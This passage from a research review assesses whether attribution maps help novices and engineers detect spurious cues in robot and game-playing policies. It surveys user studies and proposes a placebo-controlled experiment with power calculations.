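Most of the people in these studies were not the ones who would repair a robot, and the two groups want to know different things. In the dataset of Wachowiak and colleagues, people who rated their robot experience as low asked 23.3% of their questions about details of what the robot had done and 9.8% about the state of its surroundings. For people who rated their experience higher, the shares were 15.7% and 3.1%. The more experienced group asked more about how the robot would handle difficulties and how it made decisions. This group had only 24 people, and their experience was self-rated, so the figures are at best weak evidence of what engineers would ask.

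*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) compared newcomers with people who regularly work with robot arms. After trying the system, newcomers mostly made positive comments and described the task, though one worried about overfilling a glass. The experienced group commented on shaky movements, inefficient paths, and the danger that a gripper without pressure sensors could crush someone's hand. An attribution map of the camera image would not have helped with any of those concerns.

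Facts about a robot's performance may be more useful to novices than a map. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gave people information such as a robot's 40% success rate at stacking cups, or a warning that it might pick up the cup and drop it in the sink. People can use this information directly to decide whether to let the robot handle a favourite cup.

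Engineers need to know what to change, and an attribution map leaves them to work that out themselves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study designed around this need, in which a physical arm asks people for new demonstrations and explains which features it needs correction on. The study compares this with asking for demonstrations without guidance and with letting people watch the arm's current behaviour first. It measures success by whether the demonstrations teach the arm a reward closer to what people want.

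The glowing objects in virtual reality are therefore a reasonable display for a visitor but a poor one for an engineer. If a fault in training made the robot speed up as it approached low tables, a low table would glow exactly as it would if the robot were slowing down. The original gradient, with its sign and units, would let the engineer find the fault before the robot hits anything.

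## Whether maps reveal that a policy relies on the wrong cue

An engineer may be able to find a fault in a robot's policy without understanding the whole policy, by noticing that the map highlights something irrelevant to the task, such as a scratch on the table. This is probably the best practical reason to use attribution maps, and people did it fairly well in an experiment with a game-playing agent. But the cue in that experiment was easy to see, and many of the wrong cues that robots learn are harder to spot.

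### How a robot learns a wrong cue

Many robots learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the first network brakes only when the light is already on, while the second drives well.

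Some made-up numbers show why training doesn't catch this. Suppose the driver brakes 20 times in an hour and the network makes ten predictions a second, or 36,000 in all. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it makes 40 mistakes and is right 99.9% of the time. Yet a car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light can't come on until the car brakes.

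In the demonstrations, a hazard makes the driver brake and braking turns on the light, so the light is on whenever the driver brakes. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses this as its classic example of causal confusion, and treats the hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light.

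Besides using the car as an illustration, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with three Atari games and two simple control tasks. They gave some agents information about their previous action, which appeared as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. These agents needed many more demonstrations to do as well as agents without the information, or never caught up. In Pong, the agents with the information predicted the expert's moves better on new demonstrations but scored lower when they played.

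A test on new demonstrations can therefore make a faulty policy look better than a sound one. An attribution map could in principle reveal the fault before the policy controls anything, but in the brake light example this depends on which image the engineer examines. While the car is braking, the lamp is lit and blurring it changes the action, so it gets a high score. When a pedestrian steps out and the car fails to brake, the lamp is dark, and blurring a dark lamp on a dark dashboard changes almost nothing. The engineer would naturally start with the image from just before the accident, and a blur map of that image might not highlight the lamp.

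### Hint pixels in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy a stronger agent's moves and planted a wrong cue, "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the stronger agent's most likely move. Control agents saw random values in the same place. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The blur maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

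The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on the hints and one control. The students answered multiple-choice questions, watched the same videos with maps, and answered again. After the plain videos, 67.7% said that the agent with the hints mainly used the ball. After the maps, 67.7% said that it mainly used the hint pixels. They also judged which agent had the more robust strategy:

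| Answer | After plain videos | After videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

People did much better on this task than when they used maps to infer an agent's next move or goal. The task also suits maps better, because it is about which information the agent uses.

But everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group saw them twice. Some people may have changed their answers because they had a second look, or because they assumed the new pictures were meant to change their minds. I doubt this explains why 21 of the 31 students named the hint pixels, but it could explain part of the change in the robustness answers, where the correct choice gained only seven people.

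The task was also easier than the one an engineer faces. The hints were visible, stayed in one place and had nothing to do with how people play Breakout. The students could compare a faulty agent with a sound one, but an engineer often has only one policy and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Even so, 13 of the 31 students didn't pick the control agent after seeing the maps.

### When nobody says what to look for

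In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a situation closer to the engineer's, but with image classifiers instead of agents. They trained networks to estimate the age of bones from hand X-rays, to assess knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

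To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the cue's class, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The table gives the average similarity for images with the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

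| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, faulty network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty networks highlighted the tag, but so did many maps of networks that didn't rely on it. For dog breeds, the maps of the two kinds of network were almost impossible to tell apart, and plain gradients matched the ideal map better when the network was normal. An engineer who trusted these maps might retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on the background blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

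In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible wrong cues. Without a warning, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Among people who were warned and saw the maps, the median was still 3. Only people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, based on named concepts such as "tag", rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2.

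Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective. This may be slightly harsh, since people who saw maps without a warning gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4, so the maps may have made them more hesitant about the faulty one. But one-point differences are hard to interpret here, because people who had a warning and saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 and the normal one a 3. A rating also doesn't show whether someone noticed the tag.

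*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may help detect wrong cues that nobody knew about. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would show that an explanation contains the information needed to detect a wrong cue, but not that a person would notice it.

Someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs a map, because they can add the tag to other images and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify the faulty networks. A map would be most useful for raising the suspicion, but the maps in this study did that poorly.

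### Scoring how much a robot relies on the background

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, calculate how much of the attribution map falls on parts of the scene that should not matter, rather than asking a person to spot the wrong cue. They tested this method on the VLA policy π0.5, which controlled a simulated robot arm using three cameras.

Their map gives each region an Interventional Significance Score (ISS), calculated as follows:

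1. Run the policy on the original images and record its action, $a^*$.
2. Make a blurred copy of the images.
3. Divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid and choose at random which cells to keep, each with probability $p$.
4. Replace the other cells with the blurred copy and run the policy again.
5. Calculate the squared distance between the new action and $a^*$.
6. Add this number to the score of every region that was blurred.
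7. Repeat with new random masks, then divide each total by the number of times a region is blurred on average.

With $N$ masks, the score of region $i$ is

$$\text{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_i^{(k)})\, \|a_k - a^*\|^2$$

where $a_k$ is the action with mask $k$, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the mask keeps region $i$ and 0 if it blurs it. This is close to RISE, except that RISE gives credit to the regions that stay visible. Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and $p = 0.3$. Their algorithm defines $p$ as the chance of keeping a cell, which means blurring 70% of the image, but their results table calls it the "mask ratio", which suggests 30%.

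A region that the policy ignores still scores above zero. Suppose only the cup affects the action, blurring it produces a squared distance of 1, and each mask blurs 70% of the regions at random. The cup scores 1, and a patch of wall scores 0.7 because the cup is also blurred in 70% of the runs that blur the wall. The ranking is correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but a heat map of the raw scores would show the wall at 70% of the cup's brightness.

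The next step is to divide the scene into three parts: the robot, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else. The last part, called the nuisance region, includes background walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring patches that fall in this region:

$$\text{NMR@}k = \frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}$$

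Here $H_k$ is the set of highest-scoring patches that together make up $k$% of the total score, and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ is the nuisance region. If 10 of the 40 patches in $H_k$ are on the wall, the ratio for that image is 0.25. The published ratio is an average over many images.

The researchers trained π0.5 on 18 tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, running each task 25 times for each of five random seeds. With $k = 10$, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was -0.77, so the arm tended to fail more often at tasks where more of the top patches were in the nuisance region.

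### What the correlation does not settle

The researchers tried five values of $k$ and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. They say the correlation was only slightly weaker at the lowest and highest values, so this choice probably exaggerates the result only a little. The 205 points in the analysis come from just 41 tasks, and many tasks had the same success rate with every seed. Treating the data as 41 independent points still gives a 95% range of roughly -0.61 to -0.87 for the correlation, so the relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence.

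It is less clear that reliance on the background causes the failures. The arm succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the tasks it had trained on and 24.0% on the new ones. An unfamiliar scene could make the arm fail and also make the policy react to more of the image, without either effect causing the other. Calculating the correlation separately for the old and new tasks would help rule this out.

The size of the objects could have a similar effect. A random map will have a ratio of about 0.5 if the robot and the relevant objects fill half the image, and about 0.8 if they fill a fifth of it. Small objects are also often harder to grasp, so even random maps might predict success to some extent. Comparing them with the real maps would show how much better the real ones do. A more direct test would be to change the backgrounds and see whether success falls most on the tasks with high ratios.

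The ratio also requires someone to decide beforehand what is irrelevant. The simulator can label every pixel, but images from a real robot usually have to be labelled with segmentation software, which makes mistakes. Even perfect labels can be misleading. When a robot has to fetch one of two cups, the other cup counts as part of the nuisance region. But a good policy may have to look at both cups to tell them apart, which would give it a worse ratio than a policy that goes straight for the left cup.

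Zhang and colleagues also compared ISS with attention. They altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and measured whether the maps changed more when the robot's action changed more. For the three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 with ISS, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 with attention. The test design favours ISS, because ISS is calculated from changes in the action. The attention weights came from the part of the network that processes the image before the instruction has any effect, so attention from a later layer might have done better. The researchers did not test gradient maps.

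Computing an ISS map takes 5.18 seconds, and choosing an action takes 0.079 seconds. In these tests the policy made a new plan every 0.4 seconds, so mapping every plan in a 20-second run would take more than four minutes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for offline use, and they warn that its scores don't guarantee that a policy's reasoning is correct. They tested one policy in simulation and didn't test whether the maps or the ratio help people find faults.

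### Policies that ignore their instructions

Some policies rely too little on an input that should matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Adding distractor objects had little effect on five of the policies, but moving the target object caused large drops in success. The researchers conclude that the policies had memorised where the targets usually were.

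It would be hard to tell from a map that a policy relies on the wrong cue, because the map may highlight a soup can both when the policy has recognised the can and when it has only memorised the can's position. The Nuisance Mass Ratio could be close to zero in both cases.

Fei and colleagues also replaced the instruction with a blank. They report that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks and significantly worse only on the long tasks. The two teams agree about the object tasks, but the lack of a significant drop on the goal tasks is hard to reconcile with Grant and colleagues' finding that the same type of policy mostly failed those tasks without an instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

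An image map can't show that the policy is ignoring the words in its instruction. A map over the words might not show it either if the software rescales the scores, because some word will always be the brightest. The unscaled scores would be more useful, and it would be even more useful to change the instruction and see whether the robot acts differently.

Changes in lighting hurt some policies much more than others. The success rate of OpenVLA, which uses one outside camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%, while a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 68.2%. A change in lighting affects the whole image, so a policy can depend on brightness without any single region standing out on a map.

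Success fell to nearly zero when all the cameras were blacked out. Zhang and colleagues cite *LIBERO-Plus* among the sources for their claim that policies produce similar movements even without visual input. Both could be true, because a movement could keep its general direction and still miss the object. But the blackout result gives no reason to think that these policies can work without vision.

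Newer policies do much better on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the alterations and 91.2% when the instructions are reworded, with π0.5 only 2.1 points behind overall. The 91.2% doesn't show that a policy follows instructions, because rewording an instruction leaves the task the same, so a policy that ignores the words can still pass. In the 2026 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 usually picked up the original object when the instruction named another one.

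### How developers have used maps

An agent's developers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They know how they trained the agent, and they can investigate anything odd in a map.

Greydanus and colleagues made attribution maps for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that played badly. The maps highlighted the corridors where the agent had already eaten the dots, but not the ghosts. The agent was apparently using those corridors to keep track of its own position. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught. The missing penalty, which anyone can confirm without trusting the maps, plausibly explains why the agent had not learned to avoid ghosts. Retraining the agent with a penalty would show whether this was the whole problem.

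In Pong, the researchers' agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. Just before its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked because the opponent was completely predictable. If so, the agent relied on a routine instead of something on the screen, and the clue was the ball's absence from the map. But a ball can also score low because its path is easy to predict from earlier frames. Making the opponent less predictable would help distinguish these explanations.

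Beylier and colleagues checked whether agents controlling a simulated human arm relied too heavily on one sense. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the maps gave more weight to the arm's sense of its own posture than to vision. They suspected that the agents had learned where to reach without looking at the buttons. When they trained other agents with buttons that moved by up to about 10 cm, the maps gave the buttons significantly more weight (p = 0.009).

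This supports their explanation, but the new agents were also much worse at the task, with an average score of -4.5 compared with 76.4, and that difference in skill could have affected the maps. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and count how often they missed. Reaching from memory is a sensible strategy while the buttons stay in place, and becomes a fault only if the agent will have to work somewhere else.

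Developers may also use maps to look for the causes of a failure they already know about. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, found that Octo, a policy trained on data from real robots, did much worse in an industrial simulation even though the task and the images had changed little. With the help of a modified version of Grad-CAM, they identified weaknesses in how Octo generalised visually and connected words to the scene, which could explain the drop in success.

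### Which wrong cues a map can show

A map is most likely to reveal a cue that is visible, confined to one part of the image and recognisable as irrelevant. The engineer also has to look at an image that contains the cue. The table applies these conditions to a robot arm that fetches cups.

| What the policy wrongly relies on | What a map is likely to show | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| A scratch next to the usual target | A highlighted scratch | Cover the scratch |
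| The target's usual position | A highlighted cup, as for a good policy | Move the cup |
| The brightness of the room | Scores spread over the image | Dim the lights |
| The time since the task began | Nothing that represents time | Make the arm wait |
| The absence of an object | Little or nothing in the empty space | Put an object there |

Masking methods have difficulty showing that a policy relies on the absence of something, because blurring an empty patch of table leaves it looking empty. Suppose a robot arm starts moving whenever it doesn't see a hand in front of it. The map won't highlight the place where the hand would be, so the engineer will find the rule only by putting a hand, or more safely a glove on a stick, into the scene.

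The tests in the last column need no map, but each requires the engineer to think of the cue first. Lighting and timing can be changed in only a few obvious ways, so an engineer can try them on every new policy. A cluttered workshop may contain hundreds of marks, labels and tools, and testing each one would take too long. A map can save the most work here by suggesting which objects to cover first. Even if it highlights only the cup and the gripper, the engineer should still move the cup, dim the lights and make the arm wait before letting it work near people.

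## What human-subject studies would settle the question

No experiment described so far has tested whether people who see attribution maps predict a physical robot's behaviour better than people who don't. Such a test has to check people's answers against what the robot does, whereas the virtual-reality experiment with glowing objects checked them against the attribution scores.

### Questions with a right answer

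Gyevnar and Towers compare several measures of this kind and illustrate them with a small grid world where a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons. The table shows their measures applied to a robot arm.

| Measure | What people have to do | Main strength | Main problem with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the arm does next | Easy to check | The possible movements are endless, and one movement explains little of a long task |
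| Goal | Pick the goal that training rewarded | Easy to score | Each goal needs its own trained policy |
| Sub-goal | Say what the arm will try to do over the next few seconds | Suits long tasks | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Pick a change to the scene that would alter the action | Easy to check by running the policy | Finding the smallest such change takes many runs |
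| Teamwork | Finish a task with the arm without getting in its way | Close to real use | People may manage without any explanation |
| Time | Answer the questions above | Easy to record | Varies a lot for unrelated reasons |

Predicting the next action takes the most adapting, because nobody can guess the seven numbers that make up an arm's next movement. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering people a selection of actions when there are too many to list. For an arm, the sensible options are outcomes that a person can see, such as which object the gripper closes on. Clean and clumsy grasps of the same object then count as the same answer, so this version can't test whether people understand how the arm grasps.

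A map of the current image could reveal the answer, so a fairer test would show people maps of earlier runs and then ask about new scenes without a map. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used a similar design in two grid worlds, where people learned how a robot behaves and then predicted its actions in environments they had not seen.

In the new scenes, different causes should lead to different actions. In tests of a real self-driving car, described in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. In fact, the planning model had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking cut in at close range. If a researcher had asked whether the car would stop, the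 driver would have answered correctly despite misunderstanding why. The explanations that exposed the mistake, developed by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, used named concepts such as "close to cyclist", not attribution maps.

### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people which explanation they find useful would be much easier, but they can choose one that isn't the most useful. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested this with 231 people and a simulated car on a three-lane highway. People predicted the car's next moves in four scenes, received an explanation of its policy, and predicted again for the same scenes. The explanation was a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a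 short program. All four stated the car's actual rules, so they were equally faithful.

People who saw the tree predicted the car's moves better than people who saw the paragraph (p < 0.01) or the simplified text (p < 0.001), yet the simplified text got higher usefulness ratings than the tree (p < 0.05). Ratings can therefore mislead a designer even when every explanation is faithful. The result is not evidence of how good attribution maps are, because none of these explanations was an attribution map.

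Ratings also depended on things unrelated to the explanation. Some people first watched a video of the car crashing, and others watched one of it reaching the finish line. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the car and its explanations, but the video did not affect how well people predicted the car's moves.

The less experience people had with computers, the better the simplified text worked for them relative to the tree and the program. Only 46 of the 231 people reported any computer science experience, so an average over everyone mostly reflects novices' results.

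### A proposed study with 40 policies

The design below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and a pilot would probably change some of its numbers.

A simulated robot arm stands at a table with six objects, including a red cup, a blue cup and a mat. A written instruction tells it which cup to pick up. The researchers train 40 policies from demonstrations:

- For 20 sound policies, the objects change places from one demonstration to the next, so only a cup's colour shows whether it is the right one.
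- For 10 faulty policies, the requested cup always stands on the mat.
- For another 10 faulty policies, the requested cup always stands on the left.

Demonstrations like these encourage a policy to rely on the mat or the position but don't guarantee that it will, so the researchers run every policy 300 times in altered scenes: 100 with the mat under the other cup, 100 with no mat, and 100 with the requested cup on the right. They keep a policy as faulty if the arm follows the wrong cue in more than 85% of the runs that separate this cue from the requested cup. They keep it as sound if the arm follows each wrong cue in fewer than 10% of such runs. Adebayo and colleagues used the same two thresholds for image classifiers. The researchers leave out policies in between, which are probably common in practice, so that every question has a clear answer.

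Attribution scores can't replace these runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Using their scores to predict the effect of changing an input requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

The runs also let researchers check how good the maps are before anyone reads them. Suppose the maps give the mat the highest score for eight of the ten policies that rely on it. Anyone who misjudges one of those eight has misread a correct map, but if they misjudge one of the other two, the error may come from the map. Earlier experiments could not separate these two sources of error. Because maps are less likely to reveal reliance on position than on the mat, the researchers should report results for those two faults separately.

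### What a placebo reveals

Some participants must see a placebo map, which looks like a real one but contains no information about the policy. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed how much this matters in a study of 796 people and models that predict Airbnb prices. In each of ten trials, people saw two models' predictions for one listing and, for each model, a bar chart of the features it supposedly relied on. They chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on data from New York and the other on data from Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

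Each person saw one kind of bar chart, which showed SHAP values, the weights of a simple model (ridge or lasso regression), or random numbers. Half the variants used only numerical features, and the other half added categories such as room type. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Source of the bars | Numerical features only | With categories added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
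| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With categories added, SHAP beat random guessing by 19.5 percentage points but beat the placebo by only 9.3. People given the placebo may have picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy gives the right answer in six of the ten trials with categories and five of the ten without them, which fits the placebo results well. Dinu and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it needs its own experiment.

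When the data included categories, people shown genuine ridge weights did worse than people shown random bars, so real information can also mislead people. But the groups saw different models. With categories added, the two models in the SHAP variant differed much more in accuracy than the two ridge models did, which may have made the choice between them easier. In the proposed study, every group would judge the same policies from the same videos.

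### Five groups

Each person would join one group and judge 10 of the 40 policies, five sound and five faulty, without knowing how many were faulty. For each policy, everyone first watches six short clips of the arm at work. In most of them, the requested cup stands on the mat and on the left, so sound and faulty policies usually behave alike. What people see next depends on their group:

1. The video-only group watches the same clips again.
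2. The placebo group watches them with a placebo map.
3. The real-map group watches them with the attribution map.
4. The sensor group watches them with the wrist camera's view, the joint angles and the force on the gripper.
5. The similar-video group watches six other clips of the same policy in similar situations.

The video-only group also gets a second look, so the study avoids the problem with the Breakout test, where everyone saw the plain videos first and the maps second. The sensor group shows whether people need to know how the policy uses its inputs or only what the robot can sense. The study includes the similar-video group because that kind of explanation did best when Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal.

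The placebo has to look convincing, so instead of showing random specks, the software could randomly reassign the real map's scores among the six objects, keeping the same assignment for all clips of a policy. One time in six, the highest score will stay on the same object by chance. The researchers should allow this, because a placebo that never highlighted the right object would give people a clue.

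### Questions and scoring

After the clips, people answer four questions about each policy, with no map on the screen:

- Two show new scenes, such as the requested cup on the right with the mat under the other cup. People choose which object the arm will pick up.
- One describes four changes to a scene and asks which would make the arm pick up something else. The researchers have run all four, and only one has this effect.
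- One asks whether to let the arm work at a table where other people arrange the objects.

A person who always predicts that the arm will follow its instruction will be right about the sound policies and wrong about the faulty ones in most new scenes. That person would be about 50% accurate without understanding any of the policies.

The deployment question needs two scores. A hit is a faulty policy that somebody rejects, and a false alarm is a sound policy that somebody rejects. Here are two imaginary groups:

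| Group | Faulty policies rejected | Sound policies rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 70% |

If the study included only faulty policies, group A would look better, although it rejects most of the good robots too. *xSRL* (2024) already reported accuracy separately for safe and unsafe agents. It asked people about three of each in a navigation task. With its own explanations, people answered correctly 77.4% of the time for the safe agents and 60.4% for the unsafe ones. A tendency to assume that agents are safe could produce such a gap, and a single average would hide it.

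People also state how likely they think each answer is to be right, because those who saw maps of game-playing agents were often confident and wrong. Tambwekar and Gombolay combined confidence with accuracy by adding a person's confidence for a right answer and subtracting it for a wrong one. With this rule, someone who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain. Squared error avoids this:

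$$\text{penalty} = (c - y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same person now expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so they do better by stating their real confidence. Studies should still score accuracy separately, because people can lower their penalty just by becoming more cautious.

Time is useful mainly for comparing groups that are about equally accurate. In the goal experiment by Towers and colleagues, people's total time correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.325), so slow answers don't reliably indicate careful ones.

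### How many people the study needs

The main outcome is accuracy on the 20 new-scene questions. Suppose that people who see a placebo are right 60% of the time and the study should detect a rise to 70%. With 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size) and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent answers per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{0.1^2} \approx 353$$

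Twenty answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

Detecting a rise of ten points would take about 1,024 answers per group. If each person answers 20 questions, that means 52 people per group and 260 in all. Asking each person 40 questions would only reduce this to 44 per group. Detecting a rise of five points with 20 questions each would take 213 people per group.

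Many earlier experiments were too small to find such effects. Under the same assumptions, the Ms. Pac-Man prediction task by Iyer and colleagues could reliably have detected only differences of about 18 points or more.

The number of policies also matters. Suppose that a map raises accuracy by 10 points on average, but the gain varies between policies with a standard deviation of 15 points. This variation alone gives the average a standard error of 4.7 points with ten policies and 2.4 points with 40, however many people take part. If the conclusions are meant to cover other policies of the same kind, the power with 52 people per group would fall to about 65% with 40 policies and 39% with ten, so 52 is a minimum. Dinu and colleagues similarly found that the difficulty of the individual Airbnb listing had a larger effect than nearly every other factor in their study.

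Novices and engineers need separate analyses, so the full study would take 260 of each. Tambwekar and Gombolay recommend a short competence quiz because people's ratings of their own experience may be biased. If 260 robot engineers are too hard to find, the most important groups are the real-map and placebo groups, which together need 104. Testing whether maps help engineers more than novices would take about twice as many people per group as the separate analyses to detect a difference of the same size.

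### Results for and against maps

The researchers should decide what each result would mean before they collect any data. The table gives the main possibilities.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The real map beats both the placebo and video alone, with no more false alarms | Maps help people understand these policies |
| The real map and the placebo beat video alone by similar amounts | Highlighting makes people look more carefully, but the scores add little |
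| The real map beats the placebo but not video alone | The placebo misled people, and the study shows no benefit from adding a map |
| The real map raises hits and false alarms by similar amounts | Maps make people more suspicious without clearly helping them tell good policies from bad |
| The real map beats the placebo and video alone, but similar videos do better still | Maps help, but an engineer should watch more footage first |

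For the first result, both comparisons must succeed. With 69 people per group, each comparison would have 90% power, so the chance that both succeed would be at least 80%. This calculation does not include variation between policies.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't necessarily count against maps. With 52 people per group, the 95% range around a difference in accuracy is about 7 points either way. If accuracy is the same with the real map and the placebo, the study has ruled out a 10-point benefit for these policies. If accuracy is 5 points higher with the real map, the range runs from -2 to 12, and the question is still open.

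Even a clear failure would apply only to this kind of map and these tasks. A smaller experiment could let engineers change the simulated scene themselves, one object at a time, and test whether maps help them choose which object to move first. Someone who tries six objects in random order needs 3.5 attempts on average to reach the one that matters. The score would be how many fewer attempts people need with real maps than with placebo maps.

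### Cost and physical robots

The online part would be fairly cheap. Paying 260 novices for 45 minutes each would cost $2,340 before fees, at the $12 an hour that Singh and colleagues paid. Engineers would cost considerably more. Twenty questions per person is realistic, since people in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) watched and rated 20 robot videos in a session of about 15 minutes. The proposed session is longer and harder, so it would need the attention checks that Towers and colleagues say they would add to their own survey.

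Training and checking the policies takes more work than finding novices. The checks alone require 12,000 runs. At 20 seconds per run, one simulator working in real time would need 67 hours. A physical arm would need 200 hours if each run took a minute, including the time to put the cups back.

Experiments in which people meet a robot in person are usually small. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) had 15 participants, who each walked blindfolded with a robot guide dog. But people don't have to meet a robot to predict what it will do. Researchers could check eight policies on a physical arm in about 40 hours, film the arm, and show the clips online. If maps helped with the simulated arm but not with the filmed one, reflections, shadows and camera noise might have made the real maps less faithful or harder to read. The researchers could check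 whether the maps are less faithful by testing whether they still highlight the right object.

The self-driving car study combined the two approaches. Its researchers tested their explanations on a private track with a safety driver, then ran larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. MIT News reports that the explanations improved people's predictions in both. Films can't show whether someone standing next to the arm would stop it in time, so that question would still need an in-person test.

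### Whether simulated people could take part

Language models that also accept images could answer the questions in place of people, at very little cost. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies of explanations, none of which involved a robot. The average rank correlation between the models' rankings of the explanations and people's was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

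This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and half of those orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a random ranking would score that well half the time. In a study where people used explanations to improve a classifier, two of the stronger models scored -0.5. The models also received feature attributions as written numbers, so the results don't show whether they read a heat map as a person does.

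Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the model's error in reproducing it. The model is sure to put two explanations in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose that people are right 70% of the time with the real map and 60% with the placebo, while a language model simulating them is right 62% and 65% of the time. The model's errors of -8 and +5 points differ by 13 points, which is more than the real gap of 10, so it ranks the placebo above the real map. Kenny and colleagues find rankings most reliable when explanations differ in structure and have very different effects on people. A placebo is designed to look like a real map, so the most important comparison in the proposed study is one of the worst suited to simulated people.

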